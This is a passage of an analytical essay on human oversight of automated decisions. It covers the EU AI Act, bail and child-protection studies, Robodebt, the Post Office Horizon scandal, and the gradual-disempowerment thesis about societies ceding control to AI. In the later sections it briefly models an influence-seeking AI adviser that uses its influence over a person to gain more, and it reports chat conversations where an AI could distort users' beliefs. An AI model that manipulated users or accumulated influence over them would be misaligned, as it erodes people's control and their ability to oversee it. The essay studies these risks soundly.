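Someone who notices a fault, knows the work and has time to act also needs authority she can use. Laws on automated decisions usually try to provide this authority by putting a person in charge of the system with the right to overrule it. But she may not use that right if disagreeing with the software is likely to get her into trouble.

### What European law requires

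Article 14, the main rule on oversight in the EU's AI Act, covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. Under the current text, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much, interpret and overrule its output, and stop it safely.

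The duties fall more on organisations than on the overseer. The provider, which develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

If the Act applied to the hypothetical hospital's bed software, the supplier could cite the override button beside every bed as evidence of oversight. The hospital would find it harder to show that it complied, because it treats the night coordinator's overrides as poor performance, which is hard to call the support the Act requires. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no test of whether they do, such as the share of planted errors they catch.

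The Act is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, even though they can detain someone over a mistaken match.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those for hiring, credit and welfare. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety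 laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them, because they follow wrong advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He also argues that the policies themselves do harm, because they let an agency that wants to use a flawed or controversial system point to the person overseeing it as a safeguard, and let the vendor say that the system only gives advice.

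In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people, even though the company kept its method secret. The court relied on judges to limit the program's influence. They could not let the score decide the sentence, and they had to receive written warnings about its limitations. If judges cannot in practice correct for a faulty score, those warnings protect the program more than the defendant.

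Green also discusses the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 for a theft he had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photograph to security footage. Detectives received the match on a sheet that included a warning that it was only a lead, and the police chief later blamed sloppy detective work. His criticism was correct, but it also drew attention away from the software.

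Green would make institutions responsible for justifying a system before they use it. An agency would have to explain why it should use an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. For instance, a court that wanted to give judges risk scores would need evidence of how judges decide when they see the scores.

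This would have stopped some bad systems, but it sets a standard that the old way of deciding never had to meet. Nobody required proof that judges working alone predict reoffending well. If they predict it badly, a long approval process also harms people by leaving those predictions in place.

### When officials overrule the advice

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large US city. An algorithm estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges used their final say. Between October 2016 and March 2020, they overruled 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

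A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them get into trouble, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved outside, so the researchers inferred it from the results of other judges, which they could do because the court assigned cases more or less at random.

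For every 1,000 people the judges released, about 24 more missed court or were arrested again than if the judges had followed the algorithm's rankings. When they overruled the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it did, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overruled the algorithm about as often. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher after hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

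So the right to overrule can make decisions worse, even when people use it freely. Taking it away from every judge would lower the average error but lose what the best judges contribute. Angelova and colleagues therefore doubt that one oversight policy can suit everyone. Sentencing is a milder example of the same problem. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges systematically departed from an algorithm's advice, apparently because they had other aims, and that the advice did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

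Evidence from child protection is more favourable to human discretion. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 children or families reported to an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers had minutes to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of reports, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would later remove the child from home. They were free to ignore the score.

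Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of reports as before. The workers did not simply investigate the reports with the highest scores. The algorithm used past records, but the workers also knew the details of the new allegation, and their notes suggest that the score led them to consider how a family's situation had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, though they could not test this in a trial because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide.

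A second trial, described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Supervisors in Northampton County received a risk score during the trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals. The children at highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements, and fewer children were reported again for suspected maltreatment.

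The social workers in the first trial, like the bail judges, had information that the algorithm lacked, but unlike the judges they decided in a group and saw a score without a recommended action. The trial did not test these two features separately, so it is unclear how much either mattered. Both trials show that an agency can gather the kind of evidence Green asks for.

### Why it costs more to disagree

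Unlike a score, a recommendation gives the official something to depart from. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model it as a default that is harder to reject than to accept, as when a doctor fears the consequences of ignoring a recommended procedure. The hypothetical hospital's night coordinator faces this difficulty whenever she moves a patient, because she has to write a reason for overriding the software but can accept its choice without writing anything.

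Suppose she thinks that one bed assignment is wrong with probability *q*. If she accepts it and it is wrong, her managers mostly blame the software, which costs her 2. If she overrides it and it was right, they blame her, which costs her 10. Writing the reason costs another 1. Accepting therefore costs her 2*q* on average, and overriding costs 1 + 10(1 − *q*). Overriding is better for her only if

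2*q* > 1 + 10(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 11/12, or about 92%. If either mistake would do the patient equal harm, the patient is better off as soon as *q* passes 50%. At 80%, the coordinator would leave a patient in a bed that is probably wrong, and it would be in her interest to do so.

| Hospital's rules | How sure she must be before overriding |
|---|---|
| Reasons for overriding only, more blame for overriding | 92% |
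| No written reasons, more blame for overriding | 83% |
| Reasons for overriding only, equal blame of 10 | 55% |
| Reasons for both choices, equal blame of 10 | 50% |

With these invented numbers, blame deters overrides much more than paperwork does. A hospital that stopped requiring a written reason but still counted overrides against its staff would change little.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of such an effect among bail judges in Kentucky. The judges already received a prediction of each defendant's risk before June 2011, when a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money bail from people with low or moderate risk. The state continued to calculate risk the same way, and high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, provided a comparison.

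Near the cut-off, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Judges also became more lenient towards people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges learned nothing new about them from the prediction. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. But the study did not measure blame directly, and some judges may simply have wanted to follow what they saw as state policy.

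Fear of blame does not always keep people from overruling an algorithm. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges released people in more than half of the cases where the algorithm advised against it, even though they risked an obvious and public mistake. But judges are unusually independent. A junior employee depends on her managers' good opinion, and Tomašev and colleagues note that large differences in authority can stop less experienced people from voicing concerns.

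One remedy is to ask staff for reasons whether they accept or reject the system's recommendation. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every consequential decision come with a record of what would have changed it. A coordinator who accepts a recommended bed might write that she would have refused it if the patient had an infection. Someone else could then check whether the patient had one. Doing this for every bed would take too long, and tired staff would soon copy the same sentence each night. A hospital could instead ask for it in a random sample of cases, so that staff could not avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the system.

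### The person who takes the blame

People who follow a machine's advice can still be blamed for the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the system. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to the failure takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

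One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed, so the operators believed it was shut. They made serious mistakes afterwards, but they were relying on a misleading indicator.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 is harder to judge. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she crossed a road in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but that its software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever the software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors brought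 no criminal charges against Uber.

Vasquez was partly to blame, because she could have looked at the road. But Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a system that mostly worked, and decades of research had shown that people do that job badly. Uber also controlled the braking, the software and the supervision of its drivers, none of which she could change.

This helps explain why blame can influence people in different ways. A Kentucky judge who follows a recommendation can blame the state officials who issued it. A safety driver's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, so her employer can blame her for each one she misses.

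### Robodebt

An official can also lack authority because the people above her do not want to hear that a system is wrong. From 2015, the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, that sought repayment from people who had received welfare. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on it in July 2023.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year, so the scheme divided the year's income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then lost her job. She truthfully reported no income for the next 13 and received benefits. The scheme spread her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, and calculated that she had been overpaid while she was unemployed.

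Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who saw such a mismatch would usually check the real figures, often with the employer. The scheme largely removed that step and left the people who received its letters to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. At its height it sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as officers had previously handled in a year.

Many people noticed the problem. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way did not fit the law. Recipients complained as soon as the letters arrived. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials that the debts were wrong. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an averaged debt had no legal basis, and he made several more rulings like it.

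None of them could stop the scheme. Taylor could raise concerns but not change the method, and Carney could cancel only the debt in front of him. The departments did not appeal against his rulings, so no higher court considered the question, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Other recipients therefore had no way to know that someone had already won the same argument.

Ministers and department heads had the authority to stop the scheme. But the government had counted on large savings from it, and the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out the lawyers' warning. The commission found that officials later misled the national ombudsman, who investigated in 2017. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that the averaging was unlawful, and the department never had the advice finalised.

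Court cases finally forced the government to respond. Legal aid lawyers sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton in 2019, and the government reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule. They also sued on behalf of Deanna Amato. In September 2019 the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised that the scheme had no proper legal basis. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November, and days later it conceded Amato's case. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

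Anyone could check the arithmetic, and several people with relevant expertise did. Adding a human reviewer for each debt would have helped some recipients, but a reviewer ordered to use averaging would have reached the same wrong answer. The scheme needed someone who could challenge the rule itself and whom ministers could not ignore.

### Horizon

The British Post Office's Horizon system put individuals in an even weaker position. The Post Office introduced this accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office held them responsible when Horizon showed a shortfall. Software bugs caused some of these shortfalls.

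Subpostmasters noticed the errors first, because they knew their own takings. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double when she followed the helpline's instructions. But a subpostmaster had to complete the branch's accounts before she could trade into the next period. After 2005, she could choose on screen to pay a shortfall or accept it as a debt, but there was no button to dispute it. She could phone the helpline, whose staff often told callers that nobody else had the problem.

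Hamilton therefore had the final signature on the accounts, but she could not see the data that would explain them. If she signed, the Post Office could treat her as having accepted the figures, or prosecute her for false accounting if the money was missing. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the courts overturned her conviction more than a decade later. Elish's term fits the subpostmasters well, except that many of them had made no mistake.

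Fujitsu's engineers knew about some of the bugs and could alter branch records remotely. The Post Office had the authority to investigate, disclose the faults and stop prosecuting. Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. But the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate. In 2013 one of its barristers, Simon Clarke, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office still fought the subpostmasters in court for years after that.

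About 1,000 people were convicted on the basis of Horizon data, and Williams reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, had spent years collecting similar cases. He and 554 other claimants sued, and in December 2019 a High Court judge found that the original Horizon system was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament cleared most of the others in 2024.

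A change in the rules of evidence had made the prosecutions easier. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal court in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

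The presumption saves everyone time when it applies to a calculator or a speed camera. But a subpostmaster needed evidence of Horizon's faults to overcome it, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. She had to know which records to ask for before she could show that they mattered. The rule put the same kind of burden on her as the hospital puts on its night coordinator, because she needed proof only if she disagreed with the computer.

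In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should have to disclose the system's known bugs, its error reports and how its owners managed changes to it. A party that could not show good records would have to prove that the system was reliable. Whoever has the information would do the work, and ordinary computer records would not each need a full investigation. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the legal presumption that computers work correctly, which then still applied in England and Wales.

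## How a whole society could lose its influence step by step

Judges and Parliament could clear the subpostmasters because they did not depend on Horizon or the Post Office for their own work. Outsiders can often correct an institution after it has stopped correcting itself. But if courts, ministries, companies and news media all relied on AI for most of their work, there might be no outsiders left to do so.

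The possibility that a whole society could lose its influence step by step is central to the gradual disempowerment thesis. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented the thesis at a machine learning conference in *Position* (2025) and discuss each part of society at greater length in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They describe companies, officials and ordinary users handing over one task after another to AI, usually for sensible reasons, whereas most older accounts of AI catastrophe involve a machine seizing power.

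### Six premises

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. An employer who treats staff badly loses them, and a government that needs soldiers and taxpayers has to keep enough of them willing. The argument has six premises:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and states, roughly serve human interests today.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
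3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

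Most of the dispute is about the third premise. People can have influence without doing paid work, as pensioners do when they vote, own houses and choose what to buy. But their influence may still depend on other people's work, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and who could halt the economy if a government abolished pensions.

### An economy of ten people

Suppose an economy has ten people. Each earns 6 a year in wages, and one of them also earns 40 from machines she owns, so total income is 100. AI then replaces all the workers, and output rises to 300. The owner receives all of it, leaving the other nine with no income.

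The government could tax the owner's income at 20% and divide the 60 equally, which would give everyone 6, as before. The nine would be no poorer, but they would be in a weaker position. If someone cut their payments, they could object, but they could no longer strike as they could when they worked.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses, and people then cannot afford what they need to survive.

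The state could stop needing people in much the same way. If dockworkers block a port today, the government loses revenue and has to rely on police officers who may sympathise with them. If AI runs the port and machines keep order, a protest puts far less pressure on the government. Politicians might still vote on every law, but if AI systems advise them on what to pass, draft the text and interpret it afterwards, much of their control could exist in name only.

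*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with rentier states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil instead of their citizens' labour. The comparison works better for political influence than for living standards, because some Gulf states give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. Norway is only a partial counterexample. It earns a great deal from oil and is a democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

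Culture could change even while people have plenty of money. A teenager might listen to songs written by AI, get her news from an AI system and confide in an AI companion, each adjusted to hold her attention. In the past, beliefs that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them. If AI writes and distributes the material that promotes such beliefs, they could spread even while the people who hold them do badly.

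In the ten-person economy, these changes could combine. The nine want a higher tax, so the owner uses part of her fortune to lobby against it and to warn, through AI-made news stories, that it will drive business abroad. The government is inclined to listen because all its revenue comes from her, and some of the nine come to believe the stories. The tax falls to 10%, each person now receives 3, and the nine have less to spend on the next campaign.

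The same connections could protect people. Nine voters outnumber one owner, so they could raise the tax and spend some of it on independent news. Kulveit and colleagues show how losses could spread between domains, but they cannot show that losses will spread faster than corrections.

### Two firms that would both prefer to keep people

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push organisations into delegating even when their managers would rather not. Suppose two firms each decide whether to keep human decision-makers or delegate to AI. The profits in the table are assumed.

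| | Firm B keeps people | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps people** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 14 |
| **Firm A delegates** | A gets 14, B gets 4 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If B keeps its people, A gets 14 by delegating and 10 by keeping its own. If B delegates, A gets 7 by delegating and 4 by keeping its people. So whatever B does, A does better by delegating, and the same is true for B. Both delegate and get 7, although each would have got 10 if both had kept their people. They might end up worse off because they pass their savings on to customers in a price war and then pay for mistakes that their former staff would have caught.

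Suppose a law fines any firm 5 for delegating these decisions. Delegating then earns a firm 9 rather than 10 if its rival keeps people, and 2 rather than 4 if its rival delegates. Both firms now keep their people, get 10 each and pay no fine. The fine has to be more than 4, because without it a firm gains 4 by being the only one to delegate. It also has to cover every competitor, since a foreign firm outside the law could delegate and take customers from both.

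The result depends on the assumed profits. If each firm earned 12 when both delegated, the law would cost each of them 2. The case for the law would then rest on harm to other people, such as workers who lose bargaining power.

Tom Davidson, an AI risk researcher, points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that cooperation is also easier when the same competitors meet repeatedly. Suppose the two firms agree to keep their people, but one breaks the agreement and gains 4 in the first year. If its rival then delegates too, the first firm loses 3 in each later year compared with keeping the agreement, so it is worse off by the end of the third year. Davidson thinks the leaders of a few states and AI companies could cooperate for this reason, especially with AI to help them. Thousands of ordinary firms would find it much harder because they cannot easily check on one another.

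### Why there might be no way back

People would need the influence they had lost in order to win it back. Workers whom nobody needs would have no leverage in a strike, and a government may be able to manage without voters' cooperation. People might also depend on AI for food and electricity, so that switching it off would hurt them first. These are the main reasons Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible.

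*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for permanent disempowerment. People must lose both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence alone is not enough. Almost everyone in a city depends on the electricity grid, for example, but citizens can still change the laws that govern it.

A mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) deals with one obstacle to recovery, which is lost skill. Human capability *H* runs from 0 to 1, and so does *D*, the share of tasks that people delegate. Capability changes over time according to

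d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The first part of the equation is learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster when they already have some skill. The second part is forgetting, which increases as people delegate more. The numbers α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small amount that lets someone with no skill begin to learn.

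According to *The enrichment paradox*, even removing the AI completely cannot restore capability once *H* is close to zero. But the paper's equation predicts a slow recovery rather than a permanent loss. When *D* is zero, nothing is forgotten, and capability grows from any positive level. If α is 0.5 a year and ε is too small to matter, capability takes about 2.8 years to rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and about 9.2 years to rise from 0.01 to 0.5. That could still be too slow for a society that needs to keep hospitals and power stations running in the meantime.

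### Can people keep power without working?

Davidson's main objection is that income from AI has to go to someone. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, the income goes to their owners, who can use AI to invest it. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. Humans as a group would therefore stay rich, and as customers they could reject culture that harmed them. Davidson expects wealth and power to become highly concentrated, but he sees little reason to think that everyone, including the owners, would lose influence.

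He is right about the owner in the ten-person economy, but the other nine people have still lost most of their influence, and it may not console them much that a human has it. The objection narrows the thesis from all of humanity losing influence to most of humanity losing it, which is still a very serious problem.

Supporters of the thesis, including some of its authors, reply that ownership is less secure than it looks, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may have nothing left if she loses them. Votes have a similar weakness, because an election matters only if officials and soldiers act on the result. If AI does their jobs, whoever controls the AI can ignore an election without persuading thousands of people to go along.

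They also doubt that people at the top keep power just by holding office. The British tax authority collects money in the king's name, yet the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where it goes. But kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. If presidents and chief executives lost power in the same way, people would notice, and many would fight over it.

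### Would aligned AI solve the problem?

An aligned AI system reliably pursues the goals of whoever it is supposed to serve. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of the thesis either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn that they were about to lose control and could change course. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if AI were aligned, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

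David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the original papers, disagrees. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he argued that people could lose control of the future even if AI faithfully followed its operators' goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls this the "Phase 2" problem, which begins only after people have solved alignment.

Much of this disagreement is about whom the AI serves. A government AI aligned to the state as an institution might protect the state's revenue and security even when citizens, or the president, want something else. If it is aligned to the president personally, it gives one person far more power than a president has now. Both systems follow their instructions, so both would pass a laboratory test of obedience. Alignment protects the public only if someone decides that AI will serve the public and has the power to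 insist on it.

People may also come to rely on an adviser so heavily that they cannot judge its advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this with a person who follows an AI's advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the skill equation.) ε rises each time she uses the advice and falls when she stops, so an adviser that seeks influence can use its influence to gain more. But the model leaves out that people often use advice as information instead of following it. For example, a driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a different route herself. Someone who uses advice this way keeps much of her control.

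Davidson also builds the strongest version of the thesis he can. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and AI systems serve people's interests imperfectly but do not seek power. People who hand over more control get ahead of their neighbours, so they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as the idea that an AI may do as it likes with resources. Many choose AI products that play down the long-term risks. Those who object start fewer AI companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but it depends on AI remaining slightly misaligned for years, and he thinks millions of AI systems working on alignment might fix that sooner.

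### Slow institutions and angry people

In Davidson's view, a gradual problem also gives people time to understand it and respond. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to think people will have that time. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it alters society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They also see institutions as an important source of stability, though in need of serious reform. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet.

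Kapoor and colleagues also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Running a ministry and choosing a company's strategy are extremely open-ended. If AI stays weak at such work, people will keep the jobs that give them the most influence, and the third premise will hold for only part of society.

Slow change helps only if people use the time. AccComp's accountants lost their skills over seven years, and nobody at the firm noticed. Over 30 years, a ministry could lose every official who had drafted a law without AI, and going back would become harder, just as it does inside a single organisation. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that most ways of making AI reliable will involve rebuilding human work around it. If so, the slow adaptation that Kapoor and colleagues describe could be how people hand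 over influence.

Another objection, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that the thesis includes feedback that makes things worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs may organise, and politicians may compete for their votes. Jedlička expects serious social conflict before or during the spread of AI, which could divert the process or reverse it. He does not predict that the conflict would end well, and a violent struggle might do great harm without restoring anyone's influence.

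*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may never resist losing their influence over culture, because culture shapes what they want. Someone whose tastes have shifted under the influence of AI may feel that she has changed her mind, and will see no reason to protest. This is plausible but hard to test, since a lack of complaints could mean either that people haven't noticed a loss or that there was none. The paper also accepts that people can, in principle, recognise economic and political disempowerment. For example, a society is unlikely to overlook mass unemployment, even if AI has shaped its culture.

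### What researchers have observed so far

The best data come from individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and two contributors to the original thesis, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead her to hand her moral judgements to the AI or act against her own values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

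In some cases, users asked Claude for complete romantic messages, apparently sent them with few or no changes, and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me". Those who regretted it could recognise that they had lost influence over their own lives, so people can sometimes notice such losses themselves.

The share of conversations with at least moderate potential for these harms seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The trend comes from conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, so it may simply reflect a change in which users sent feedback.

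We can infer little about society as a whole from these results. A woman who lets Claude write her love letters can still vote and go on strike, and a government can ignore even well-informed citizens who never use AI. Sharma and colleagues describe the society-wide scenario as more permanent and structural than anything they measured.

Evidence from workplaces is also indirect. *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes MIT research at over 20 companies, where staff were shifting towards supervision. These staff may have more influence than before, or they may approve whatever appears on their screens. The article describes the wider loss of influence as a possible future that nobody has measured.

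The claims about whole societies are forecasts, and none of this shows that any government has become less responsive because AI replaced its citizens' work. The forecasters differ widely. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

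### Measuring influence

Better measurements could narrow these differences. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, but each could change for reasons unrelated to lost influence.

| What to track | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | It can fall while taxes and widely held shares keep most people secure |
| Share of major company decisions made by AI | People may have set the goals and kept the ability to reverse the decisions |
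| Share of popular culture produced by AI | People may choose it freely and stop when they tire of it |
| Complexity of new laws | Laws can grow longer without any help from AI |

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that figures on AI use do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who write all their code with AI, for example, may be getting exactly the software they want. The paper suggests interviewing users, asking whether they can predict what a system will do, and sending overseers planted errors to see whether they approve them. Planted errors give the clearest answer, as they did in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. But they would not have exposed the problem in Robodebt, where people spotted the error but could not get anyone to act on it.

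Good results can also hide a decline in people's skills. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses simulated people to examine whether a human and an AI can perform well together while the human gets worse. The simulation avoids exposing real people to harm, but it assumes how people lose skills, so it can only help to design measurements. Even for military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. It suggests following the same systems over time to detect a loss before it becomes serious.

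A more direct test would be to study cases where the public wanted one thing and an AI-run institution was heading towards another. Researchers could record how often the public got its way and how much time, money and effort that took. If the public got its way less often over ten years, that would be better evidence of lost influence than any figure on how many people use AI.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

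Kulveit and colleagues suggest both limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. Governments could require human decisions in critical roles or restrict AI systems from owning property. But the people in those roles may end up just signing off on what an AI system recommends, and a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't, just as a single firm would. International agreements could help if each country could check that the others were complying.

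Governments could also tax income from AI and share the revenue. *Token Taxes* proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and recommends passing the law before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. That timing makes sense because the nine workers in the ten-person economy have the most power to demand a tax while the owner still needs them. But the tax would replace only their wages, not the bargaining power that came with their work, so they could no longer strike if a later government repealed it.

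Another proposal is to give each person an AI delegate that represents her interests in politics. Davidson thinks this could fix many of the problems with oversight. A delegate could read every draft law and warn her about the ones that would affect her. Its value depends on whether she can tell when it represents her badly, and on whether the state allows citizens to have systems as capable as the state's own.

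Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence. A government could apply this by keeping some courts and tax offices able to work without AI, and by regularly testing that they can. That would cost money every year, and the spending would look more wasteful with each year that the AI systems ran without a serious failure.

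Safeguards can also do harm if they last too long. Davidson objects to keeping people in charge after there is strong evidence that AI would serve them better, because human leaders can be selfish and incompetent. Limits that expire unless a legislature renews them would partly meet this objection. They would also give companies that profit from delegation a fixed date by which to lobby against renewal, when the public might have less influence than it had when the limits began.

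## Why good performance comes to seem reason enough

People seldom ask for safeguards against a system that seems to be working well. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, noticed something similar in his own thinking about the hydrogen bomb. He told a US security board in 1954 that the 1949 design made little technical sense, so people could still argue that the country should not want the weapon even if it could have it. The 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", and he thought the only problem left was what to do with the bombs.

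In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner quotes this testimony as a sign that nobody expects people to resist the temptation of technical success anymore. He is one of several writers who tried to explain why people come to value what a machine does well over what they wanted it for. Some think people lose sight of their aims, while the historian Lewis Mumford thought they give up control in exchange for benefits.

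### Means that turn into ends

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *La technique* (1954; translated as *The Technological Society*, 1964) that modern societies care more about means than ends. He used "technique" to mean every standardised, rational procedure for reaching a goal, so an office's filing rules count as well as its computers.

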